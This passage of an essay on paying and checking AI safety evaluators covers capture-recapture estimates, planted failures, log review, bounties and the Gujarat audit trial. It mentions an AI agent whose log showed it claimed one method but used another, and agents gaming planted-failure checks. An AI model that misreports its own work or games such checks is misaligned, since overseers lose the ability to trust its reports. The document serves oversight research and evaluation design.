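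Shared methods have a similar effect. In a system with 20 failures, evaluators who use the same public collection of attacks might have 9 findings in common instead of 6. The estimate would fall to about 13, which is the number they have already found, although 7 failures remain. If the evaluators divide the work, with one testing cyberattacks and the other deception, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. The developer therefore needs evaluators who look for the same kinds of failure using different methods. It also needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for when two findings count as the same failure.

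Two evaluators who wanted to look thorough could share findings before reporting. If all 10 failures the second evaluator reported were also on the first one's list of 12, the estimated total would be 12, and no failures would seem to remain undiscovered. The developer can make this harder by not telling either evaluator who the other is.

Capture-recapture helps least when both evaluators find no faults, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The developer could ask them to list minor faults as well and base the estimate on those, but an evaluator who is good at finding minor faults can still miss a dangerous one.

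A related method needs only one searcher. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a language model knows but hasn't yet mentioned, much as ecologists estimate the number of species they haven't seen. The same approach can be applied to failures. Suppose an AI agent collects 200 dangerous answers of 30 kinds, 12 of which have appeared only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next dangerous answer will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. But this estimate applies only if the agent keeps searching in the same way. A low figure may mean that the agent's current method finds few new failures while other methods would still find many.

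### Paying for a second opinion

A developer can also pay someone to recheck part of an evaluator's work. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, models a buyer who sees a rough first signal of how well someone worked and can pay for an inspection. The buyer announces beforehand which signals will lead to an inspection and what it will pay in each case. The first signal could be the evaluator's report to the developer, and the inspection could be a second evaluator's search of the same area.

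If the first signal gives no information about effort, the cost of inspection can cancel out the whole gain from careful work. In one example, careful work costs 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, and an inspection that shows whether the work was careful also costs 1. The buyer has to pay for both, so it gains nothing. A clean report on a system that is very probably safe gives almost no information about effort, because the evaluator would most likely have issued the same report without searching.

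The buyer might save money by inspecting at random. Another of their examples, put in terms of an evaluation, has three ways to work:

| What the evaluator does | Cost to the evaluator | Chance that the report looks good | Chance that an inspection goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Thin search, sloppy report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Thin search, polished report | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

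An inspection costs the developer 1. If the developer inspects every report that looks good, it has to pay 16.7 for each one that passes to make careful work worthwhile. It spends 6.6 on average, including inspections. This is much more than the work costs because these signals barely distinguish careful work from shortcuts.

Now suppose the developer inspects at random and can promise any reward. It can motivate careful work while inspecting only 1% of the good-looking reports if it pays about 5 for each of the rest and about 833 for each that passes inspection. Its average cost falls to 6.006. If it inspects 0.1% and pays about 8,333 for passing, the cost falls to 6.0006. The developer can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising more, but it can't stop inspecting altogether, because the evaluator would then gain more from a polished report than from careful work.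 No contract is therefore best, so there is no Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the side that moves first makes its best choice knowing how the other will respond. Few developers could afford the promised reward, and most evaluators wouldn't work for a tiny chance of receiving it.

Garbuz and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. One is that the developer agrees never to pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. With this restriction, the developer in the example inspects 62.5% of the good-looking reports, pays 13.3 unless the inspection goes badly, and spends 6.375 on average.

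The developer may instead be unable to commit to how often it inspects. It must then set payments so that inspecting and not inspecting cost it the same, or the evaluator would expect it always to choose the cheaper option. The developer inspects 52.5% of the good-looking reports and spends 6.315. Random inspection therefore saves only 3% to 4% here without the extreme rewards.

Paying the evaluator in full unless an inspection goes badly would suit AI evaluation, since a second evaluator may find a failure that the first should have caught. But in this example, even a careful evaluator fails 40% of inspections, so it would often lose money through bad luck. Letting the developer decide when to inspect creates a different problem, because a developer eager to release its system has little reason to pay for another search after a clean report, and the evaluator may count on that.

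An evaluator can also prepare for the inspection. If the second evaluator only reruns recorded tests, the first need only make sure those tests are repeatable and can neglect everything else. The developer can prevent this by choosing an area at random after the report arrives and asking the second evaluator to search it afresh. But the second evaluator's effort is just as hidden as the first's, so the developer may need plants to check that too.

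### When the first signal decides

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) quantify the idea of paying for a costly check only after certain first signals. Their customer buys answers from an AI company and cannot see whether the company used a cheaper model. The first signal, which is free, is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. The costly check is a person's judgment of whether the answer beats a reference answer from GPT-4. They assume that each winning answer is worth $2 to the customer.

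Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but checks short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. Short answers are worth checking because the most expensive of the three models tended to write shorter answers than the cheapest one. The customer gains $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract in which the answer's length doesn't decide whether to check. Saig and colleagues calculated these figures from real data on the models' answers, but no company had to respond to the contract.

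In the second case, the customer runs two tests on a piece of software and can pay for eight more. If further tests are cheap, the customer should run them after the first two both succeed. If they are more expensive, it should run them only after both fail, and above a certain price it should never run them. A developer that rechecks only suspicious-looking reports may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

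Planted failures could serve as the first signal in an AI evaluation. Suppose the developer thinks a full search and a cursory one are equally likely, with the same chances of finding plants as before. If the evaluator finds four or five plants, the probability that it searched fully is 96%. If it finds two or fewer, the probability is 6%. If it finds exactly three, the probability is 61%, so a second opinion would be most informative then. A developer that sought one only in that case would need it in about 17% of evaluations. But an evaluator that knew this rule could avoid the second opinion by finding a fourth plant, so it is even more important that the plants leave no clues.

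### What logs reveal

Evaluators can also share records of their search, such as the prompts they tried, the system's answers and the computing power they used. Human evaluators do a lot of thinking that is never logged, so these records are most complete when AI agents do the searching. A log can then capture every tool an agent used, every result it received and much of its written reasoning.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read logs from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, beginning with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They found errors or ambiguities in half of the 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share that agents completed correctly in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. An evaluator that reported only the original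 score would have badly underestimated the agents, and readers couldn't have told from the score that the evaluator hadn't checked the tasks.

Those logs recorded the systems under test, but logs of an AI agent running the evaluation can be just as revealing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents a tool that makes a model continue raw text, which can bring out things it hides in conversation. In two thirds of those runs, the agents never used the tool. Other agents received summaries of an earlier automated audit. Those that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half used their questions to follow up ideas from the audit. A developer that saw only the agents' final guesses would not have known how they used the tool or the summaries.

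A log can also show that an evaluator didn't use the method it claims. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to use capture-recapture to estimate how many useful documents a group of sources contained. The agent named the method, but its log showed that it had scaled up from a small sample instead. It had downloaded the data needed to measure the overlap that capture-recapture relies on, but never used that data.

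The amount of computing used is a much weaker measure. Every agent in *AuditBench* wrote about 25,000 tokens before making its guesses, yet the success rate ranged from 22.3% with the least helpful tool to 58.0% with the best. Some tools used additional computing power, but a developer could have learned almost nothing about the quality of the agents' search from how much they wrote.

An evaluator that expects its attempts to be counted can raise the count by making more of them. For example, an AI agent can easily rephrase one failed attack ten thousand times. Counting only distinct attacks would help, but in the experiment on paying for novelty, participants varied their messages without getting consistently more varied replies.

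An agent's written reasoning may not give the real reason it abandoned an attack, either. Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which a model's reasoning did not faithfully reflect what drove its behaviour.

Somebody also has to read the logs, which can run to millions of tokens. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using language models for this, with people checking a sample of the models' judgments. One objection is that the model may be as unreliable as the agent whose log it reads. They answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is convincing for a question such as whether the evaluator ever tested for deception, but less convincing for whether the evaluator left better attacks untried.

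### What evaluators lose by sharing logs

A full log reveals to the developer methods that evaluators have good reasons to keep private. Evaluators may then have to replace tests that took months to build, and rivals could copy those tests if the log spread further. If evaluators expect this, they may save their best attacks for another client or leave them out of the log.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and restricting who can read the logs. But they warn that a reader who lacks an agent's full instructions may be unable to tell whether the agent cheated, so removing details can prevent that check. An independent reader could instead see the whole log and tell the developer only which areas the evaluator covered, how many different approaches it tried, and whether the report matches what it did. The developer may already have the prompts if the evaluator used the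 developer's interface, so this mainly protects the evaluator's tools, its scoring and the reasoning behind its choices.

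## How should evaluators be paid, and by whom?

Planted failures, second opinions and logs help a developer judge how well an evaluator searched. They change how the evaluator searches only if it has something to gain or lose from the results, usually pay. A developer can offer a flat fee, a bounty for each confirmed failure, a bonus that changes over time, or a fee that the evaluator loses if a failure it missed later appears. The choice affects how hard the evaluator works and whether it exaggerates, withholds findings or turns the job down.

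### What each kind of pay buys

The table uses the earlier example, in which a system has a 50% chance of containing a failure, a day's search costs $1,000, and the evaluator cares only about money. In the last row, a missed failure has a 50% chance of being discovered after release.

| Pay | Longest search (days) | Average payment | Chance that the evaluator earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $14,000 | 0 | $14,000 | 0% |
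| Bounty of $50,000 | 13.9 | $18,750 | 62.5% |
| Both of these | 13.9 | $32,750 | 0% |
| $100,000 held back, lost if a missed failure appears | 13.9 | $93,750 | 6.25% |

Evaluators accept a flat fee most readily, and it gives them no reason to exaggerate. But it also gives them no financial reason to report a failure when doing so could lose them future work, such as the $30,000 of work in the earlier example.

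A $50,000 bounty more than makes up for that loss, so the evaluator reports what it finds. But with only a bounty, the evaluator earns nothing in five out of eight evaluations, and a small organisation may refuse those terms. Adding a $14,000 fee covers the cost of the longest search. The fee doesn't affect when the evaluator stops searching, because the evaluator keeps it whether it stops or continues.

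Bounties also encourage false alarms. Suppose an evaluator can write up a doubtful finding in an hour, at a cost of $125, and the developer accepts one in a hundred such findings. Each submission is worth $500 on average, so the evaluator should send in as many as it can. If the developer deducts $600 for every rejected submission, these doubtful submissions lose money, while a finding with an even chance of acceptance is still worth nearly $25,000.

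*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar rules for people who try to extract harmful information from an AI system. The developer could penalise each wrong submission heavily. It could instead allow submissions without penalty but limit them to one every five minutes, as Anthropic did in a bounty programme. Or it could tell participants the correct answer beforehand, so that they recognise it when the system gives it.

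A bounty may not reward careful work if the developer ends the evaluation at the first find. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows a similar problem for companies that sell access to AI models. In one example, the better model succeeds 1.22 times as often as the cheaper one but costs about 3.4 times as much to run. A customer who pays per success and leaves after the first pays once, whichever model the seller uses. Reaching that success costs the seller about 2.75 times as much with the better model, so it uses the cheaper one. An evaluator with plenty of time could likewise prefer cheap, slow attacks to careful ones. A deadline makes this less attractive, because the slow attacks may not succeed in time.

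Holding back $100,000 works like the earlier threat of losing that much in future work, and makes finding a failure worth as much to the evaluator as the $50,000 bounty does. It also discourages the evaluator from hiding a failure to please its client, since doing so puts the money at risk. The drawback is that the developer pays the full amount for every safe system, and the average payment is five times that of the bounty. In this example, a holdback below $40,000 gives the evaluator no reason to start looking.

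An evaluator with a fee at risk also has a reason to list many vague warnings, so that it can claim to have mentioned whatever goes wrong. The developer can prevent this by counting only failures that the report shows how to reproduce. Millions of users may find a failure that no careful team could have found in two weeks, so someone has to decide which misses were the evaluator's fault. It should be someone other than the developer, because the developer saves $100,000 by blaming the evaluator.

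Paying only for reports that turn out to be right is even more expensive when most systems are safe. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) mentions a 2012 model of this kind by Gerardi and Maestri. Suppose 10% of systems contain a failure, and $10,000 of work finds three quarters of the failures. An evaluator that gives every system a clean report without doing the work is right 90% of the time. Doing the work raises this to 97.5%, so the payment for a correct report must be at least $133,000 to make the work worthwhile, and the developer makes that payment almost every time. A bounty of the same size for finding a failure gives the same incentive and costs $10,000 on average.

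### When evaluators can hide a promising lead

A developer could also change the bounty during the search. Li (not the Li who studied conservative committees) considers a worker trying to achieve a success, such as showing that a drug works, on a project that may be good or bad. Before any success, the worker may privately see a hint that the project is good, such as a promising microscope reading. For an AI evaluator, the success would be a confirmed failure in the model, and the hint might be an odd answer suggesting that a failure is close.

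If the employer could see the hint too, it would cut the bonus, because a worker who knows the project is good needs a smaller reward to continue. When only the worker can see the hint, the worker has a reason to hide it to avoid the cut. Li proves that the employer can then do no better than announce a schedule of bonuses by date and pay them regardless of what the worker reports along the way.

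In Li's example, each period of work costs 1 and has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and 10% if it is bad. A good project also has a 10% chance per period of producing a hint, and the worker starts out 75% sure that the project is good. The best bonuses for success are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods and 2 from then on. Once the bonus falls to 2, a worker who has seen a hint knows the project is good and continues, because the expected earnings of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per period just cover the cost. A worker who has seen no hint expects only 0.42 and quits. The employer therefore keeps only the workers who have seen a hint, without having to ask them.

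The bonuses rise at first because a hint is worth more to the worker when it comes early. A worker who learns in the first period that the project is good can work for the remaining high bonuses with more confidence. This gives the worker an extra reason to work early on, so the first bonuses can be slightly lower. Li also shows that the same schedule is best if the worker can prove that a hint is real. The worker then can't invent hints but can still hide real ones.

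The rising part of the schedule does not suit AI evaluation, because it depends on the employer seeing a success as soon as it happens, and an evaluator can delay reporting a failure it has found. In Li's example, a worker who succeeded in the first period could wait until the third to report it and collect 3.68 instead of 3.57. Li finds that if workers don't mind waiting for their money, the best schedule for a search of a given length never rises. In the example, it is a constant bonus of about 3.56. This costs the employer little, because the worker's average profit rises only from about 0.62 to 0.63.

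Li's other conclusion, that pay should not depend on reported leads, carries over better. Sharing a promising lead in the first week should not reduce an evaluator's bounty, though the developer could still use the lead to decide whether to extend access. The US National Institutes of Health handles research grants similarly. It generally sets the amount for each year at the start and uses progress reports to decide whether to continue funding.

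A hint in Li's model proves that the project is good, but an evaluator's lead, such as a strange answer, may mean nothing. Li shows that a posted schedule is still close to optimal if the hint is nearly conclusive, but the general case is much harder to solve. The informed worker in the model can also keep working until they succeed, whereas an evaluator usually loses access on a fixed date.

An evaluator may also learn privately that its search is hopeless, perhaps because a filter blocks every attack of the kind it is trying. Li finds conditions under which the employer loses nothing by not seeing this, because a worker paid only for success will stop anyway. An evaluator paid by the day would have a reason to keep quiet and continue billing.

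### Paying for evidence of safety as well as failure

A developer deciding whether to release a system would also like evidence that it is safe. In Zou's model, a buyer must choose between two actions, and an expert has a private opinion about which is right. She reports this opinion, then chooses which side to look for evidence on and how hard to look. Any evidence she finds is conclusive, and she can withhold it but not fake it.

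Zou shows that no payment scheme serves the buyer better than one that pays only for evidence, and not for opinions or unsuccessful searches. When searching is easy, the buyer should offer equal rewards for evidence on either side. Each expert then looks for evidence of what she already believes, since that gives her the best chance of earning the reward. Her search can still inform the buyer if it fails, because easy searches can be so thorough that finding nothing suggests she was wrong.

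When a full search costs more than about 5% of the loss from a wrong decision, the buyer should switch to rewarding evidence on one side only, even though both sides matter equally. Experts who lean the other way then look for evidence that would overturn their own view, and such evidence always changes the decision. At the switch, the reward rises from 16% to 18.5% of the loss from a wrong decision, but the chance of paying it falls from 73% to 45%, so the average payment drops by about 30%.

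An ordinary bounty rewards AI evaluators for evidence of failure, so it gets little work from those who think the system is safe. In this model, an expert's effort is proportional to how likely she thinks she is to find the rewarded evidence, up to a maximum. At the switch, an expert who puts the chance of a failure at 50% searches at over 90% of full effort, while one who puts it at 5% searches at about 9%.

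Zou leaves the case of experts who care about the buyer's decision to future work. An evaluator that wants dangerous systems kept off the market may look hard for failures even without a reward, but it might also withhold evidence that a system is safe.

### What could count as proof of safety?

Evaluators can be rewarded equally for finding a system safe or unsafe only if they can produce evidence of safety that others can check. A clean report doesn't qualify, because it shows only that the evaluator found no problems.

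Some narrow claims can be checked completely. For example, anyone with access can confirm that a test machine has no internet connection. Such evidence is close to conclusive, but it covers only one property of one part of the system.

A clean random sample covers more. The earlier sample of 3,000 answers, for example, would probably expose a system that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand. But an evaluator that is rewarded for a clean sample might choose easy questions, or draw several samples and submit the best. If it secretly drew 20 samples of 3,000 answers from such a system, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean sample. Someone else therefore has to draw the sample, and the evaluator should earn the same whatever the result.

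An open bounty that nobody claims is also some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger if the bounty is large and has been open for a long time. It is weak evidence if few skilled people know about the bounty or think it is worth their time.

Clymer and colleagues propose testing safeguards against misuse by measuring how long skilled red-teamers need to get harmful answers out of the system. A long time may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the red-teamers made little effort. Paying them more when the safeguards look strong would reward them for doing nothing, so the proposal is to pay them for making the system look dangerous.

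### How one proposal would motivate red teams

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that uses two groups of red-teamers. Contractors get a flat wage and a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. Members of the public can join a bounty programme that pays only for harmful requests they get the system to fulfil. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to keep the rest from getting bored. Red-teamers should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders would profit from a release.

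The proposal does not test whether these rules make anyone work harder, and dropping weak performers could wrongly remove good contractors when failures are rare. If ten equally good contractors each have a 20% chance of success in a month, about eight will have no success that month. The developer would mostly be punishing bad luck, and contractors who knew this might stick to easy requests. Planting failures for contractors to find would let the developer compare them more fairly.

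The bonus also gives contractors a reason to under-report their hours, because a harmful answer obtained in less time implies more risk. Under-reporting makes the system look more dangerous than it is, so it might delay a release but is unlikely to hide a problem.

### When a company chooses its own auditor

All these payments work better if the developer wants to know about failures. A developer that mainly wants a pass can look for an evaluator who will give it one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this problem in pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

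Since 1996, certain industrial plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure pollution three times a year. The formal safeguards were that auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average price was lower than the estimated cost of a proper audit at most plants. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

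The two-year trial covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues chose half of them at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20% chance of a check;
- in the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these checks.

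Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of that cut. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

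The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues report non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting in the second year. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, describes these payments as a bonus. Random assignment may have mattered because plants could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome result. The higher fee may have given auditors more to lose. There is no good reason to expect the same 80% reduction from central payment alone.

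The auditors' work in the trial was also closer to running a fixed test suite than to open-ended search. A second team could check whether an auditor's figure was plausible by measuring the same pollutant at the same place a couple of weeks later, but nobody can check in this way whether an AI evaluator overlooked a clever attack. The results are good evidence that pay and checks can make auditors report routine measurements honestly, but weaker evidence that they can make anyone search more imaginatively.

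Thomas Hubbard's 1998 study of vehicle inspections in California points to a similar conflict of interest. Drivers could choose which private garage tested their car's emissions, and Hubbard found evidence that inspectors helped cars pass. A garage that wants a driver's future business has much the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that wants to be rehired.

### Who else could pay AI evaluators

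A levy would be closest to the Gujarat arrangement. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult in such a small field, because it might send biology specialists to test for cyberattacks. The body could draw only from evaluators with the right skills, but if just three organisations qualify, each developer would still deal repeatedly with the same few.

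An insurer that covers harm from an AI system has its own reason to want failures found, but that reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds the policy limit. If a failure could cause $1 billion of damage and the insurer would pay only the first $10 million, finding it is worth far less to the insurer than to society. A regulator could consider all of the harm, and a law could let it demand access. However, the regulator would depend on public budgets and might face political pressure to approve a popular product.

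None of these payers can see the evaluator's effort any better than the developer can, so they would need the same checks. The developer would also keep some influence through the access it grants, whoever pays. In Gujarat, the authorities could close a plant that didn't submit an audit. An AI developer that faces no comparable penalty can give an unwelcome evaluator less time or a worse connection.

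Governments could also pay private firms to regulate, an arrangement some economists call a regulatory market. Bova and others argue in *Both eyes open* (2023) that "vigilant incentives" would help such a market improve AI safety. Under these incentives, private regulators are paid unless they are found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This resembles a held-back fee and addresses a weakness of bounties. If good evaluation makes developers more careful, there are fewer failures left to find, so evaluators who rely on bounties lose income. A vigilant incentive still pays for work on safe systems, but it depends on somebody discovering what the regulators missed.

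There is little evidence on how much harm the present arrangement does in AI. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. In their case study, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between the companies' scores and their customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. That result is about how benchmarks are designed, not who pays for them. They also set some features of the simulation by hand, including how much each group of customers values each ability. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how much changing the payer would help.

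Dave and colleagues also mention that in 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, including some on pay that depends on results. A complete ban on such pay would stop developers from buying clean reports, but it would rule out bounties. A narrower rule could forbid only pay that rises when the system passes.

### A contract for four weeks

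The sample contract below covers 20 working days for an evaluator whose costs are $1,000 a day. An independent third party holds the money, and a panel that the developer doesn't control judges the findings.

| Clause | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| **Criterion.** Before access begins, both sides sign a rule that one confirmed failure of an agreed severity stops the release until the developer has made repairs and the system has passed a full retest. | The evaluator would otherwise doubt that the developer will act, and the two sides can describe serious failures in advance. |
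| **Choice of evaluator.** The developer deposits the money, and the third party draws the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations. | Several organisations are qualified, and the developer can't punish them later by restricting access. |
| **Fee.** The evaluator gets $20,000, in weekly instalments. | A small organisation can't risk four weeks of unpaid work. |
| **Planted failures.** The evaluator gets $48,000 if it finds at least four of five planted failures. It doesn't know how many there are. | The planted failures look like real ones, and a full search finds each with probability 0.8. |
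| **Bounty.** Each distinct confirmed failure earns $40,000, on any day and whatever the verdict. | The evaluator can choose when to report, and expects a find to cost it less than $40,000 in future work. |
| **Leads.** Reporting a promising lead can earn more time with the system but never changes the bounty. | The evaluator would hide leads if reporting them reduced its pay. |
| **Feedback.** The developer shares its known failures and test results on the first day. The panel rules on each reported failure within two days. | The evaluator cares enough about the bounties to continue after the verdict is settled. |
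| **False alarms.** After five rejected submissions, each further one costs $600. | The panel is fair, and a careful evaluator rarely has more than five findings rejected. |
| **Random sample.** The third party draws 3,000 questions, and the evaluator grades the answers for no extra reward. | The questions resemble real use, and the evaluator grades them honestly. |
| **Second search.** After the report, the third party picks one area in five at random for another evaluator to search afresh. | The second evaluator uses different methods and works hard. |
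| **Holdback.** The evaluator gets a further $10,000 after six months, unless the panel decides that it missed a failure it should have found. | Missed failures come to light within six months, and the panel can tell an excusable miss from a careless one. |

The planted-failure bonus is meant to pay for effort. In the earlier example, where the evaluator could also choose a partial search at half the cost, the bonus had to be 2.39 times the extra cost of a full search over a cursory one. If a cursory search costs almost nothing, that extra cost is about $20,000 here, and the bonus is about $48,000. The bounty is mainly meant to ensure that the evaluator reports real failures, so it can be smaller than one that has to motivate the whole search.

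If the system has a 50% chance of containing one failure, and a 20-day search finds it 86% of the time, the developer pays the evaluator about $82,000 on average for $20,000 of work. If the chance of a failure is 10%, the average is about $69,000. The panel, the planted failures and the second search cost extra.

The planted-failure bonus is the largest payment, and it depends on one of the weakest assumptions, that evaluators can't tell planted failures from real ones. An evaluator that can recognise planted failures by the traces they leave can collect the $48,000 bonus without searching properly for anything else. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance of a real failure, a day of searching earns it less than $500 on average from the bounty and the holdback, which is half of what the day costs. The developer would have to offer about $675,000 to get 20 days of searching from that evaluator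 with a bounty alone.
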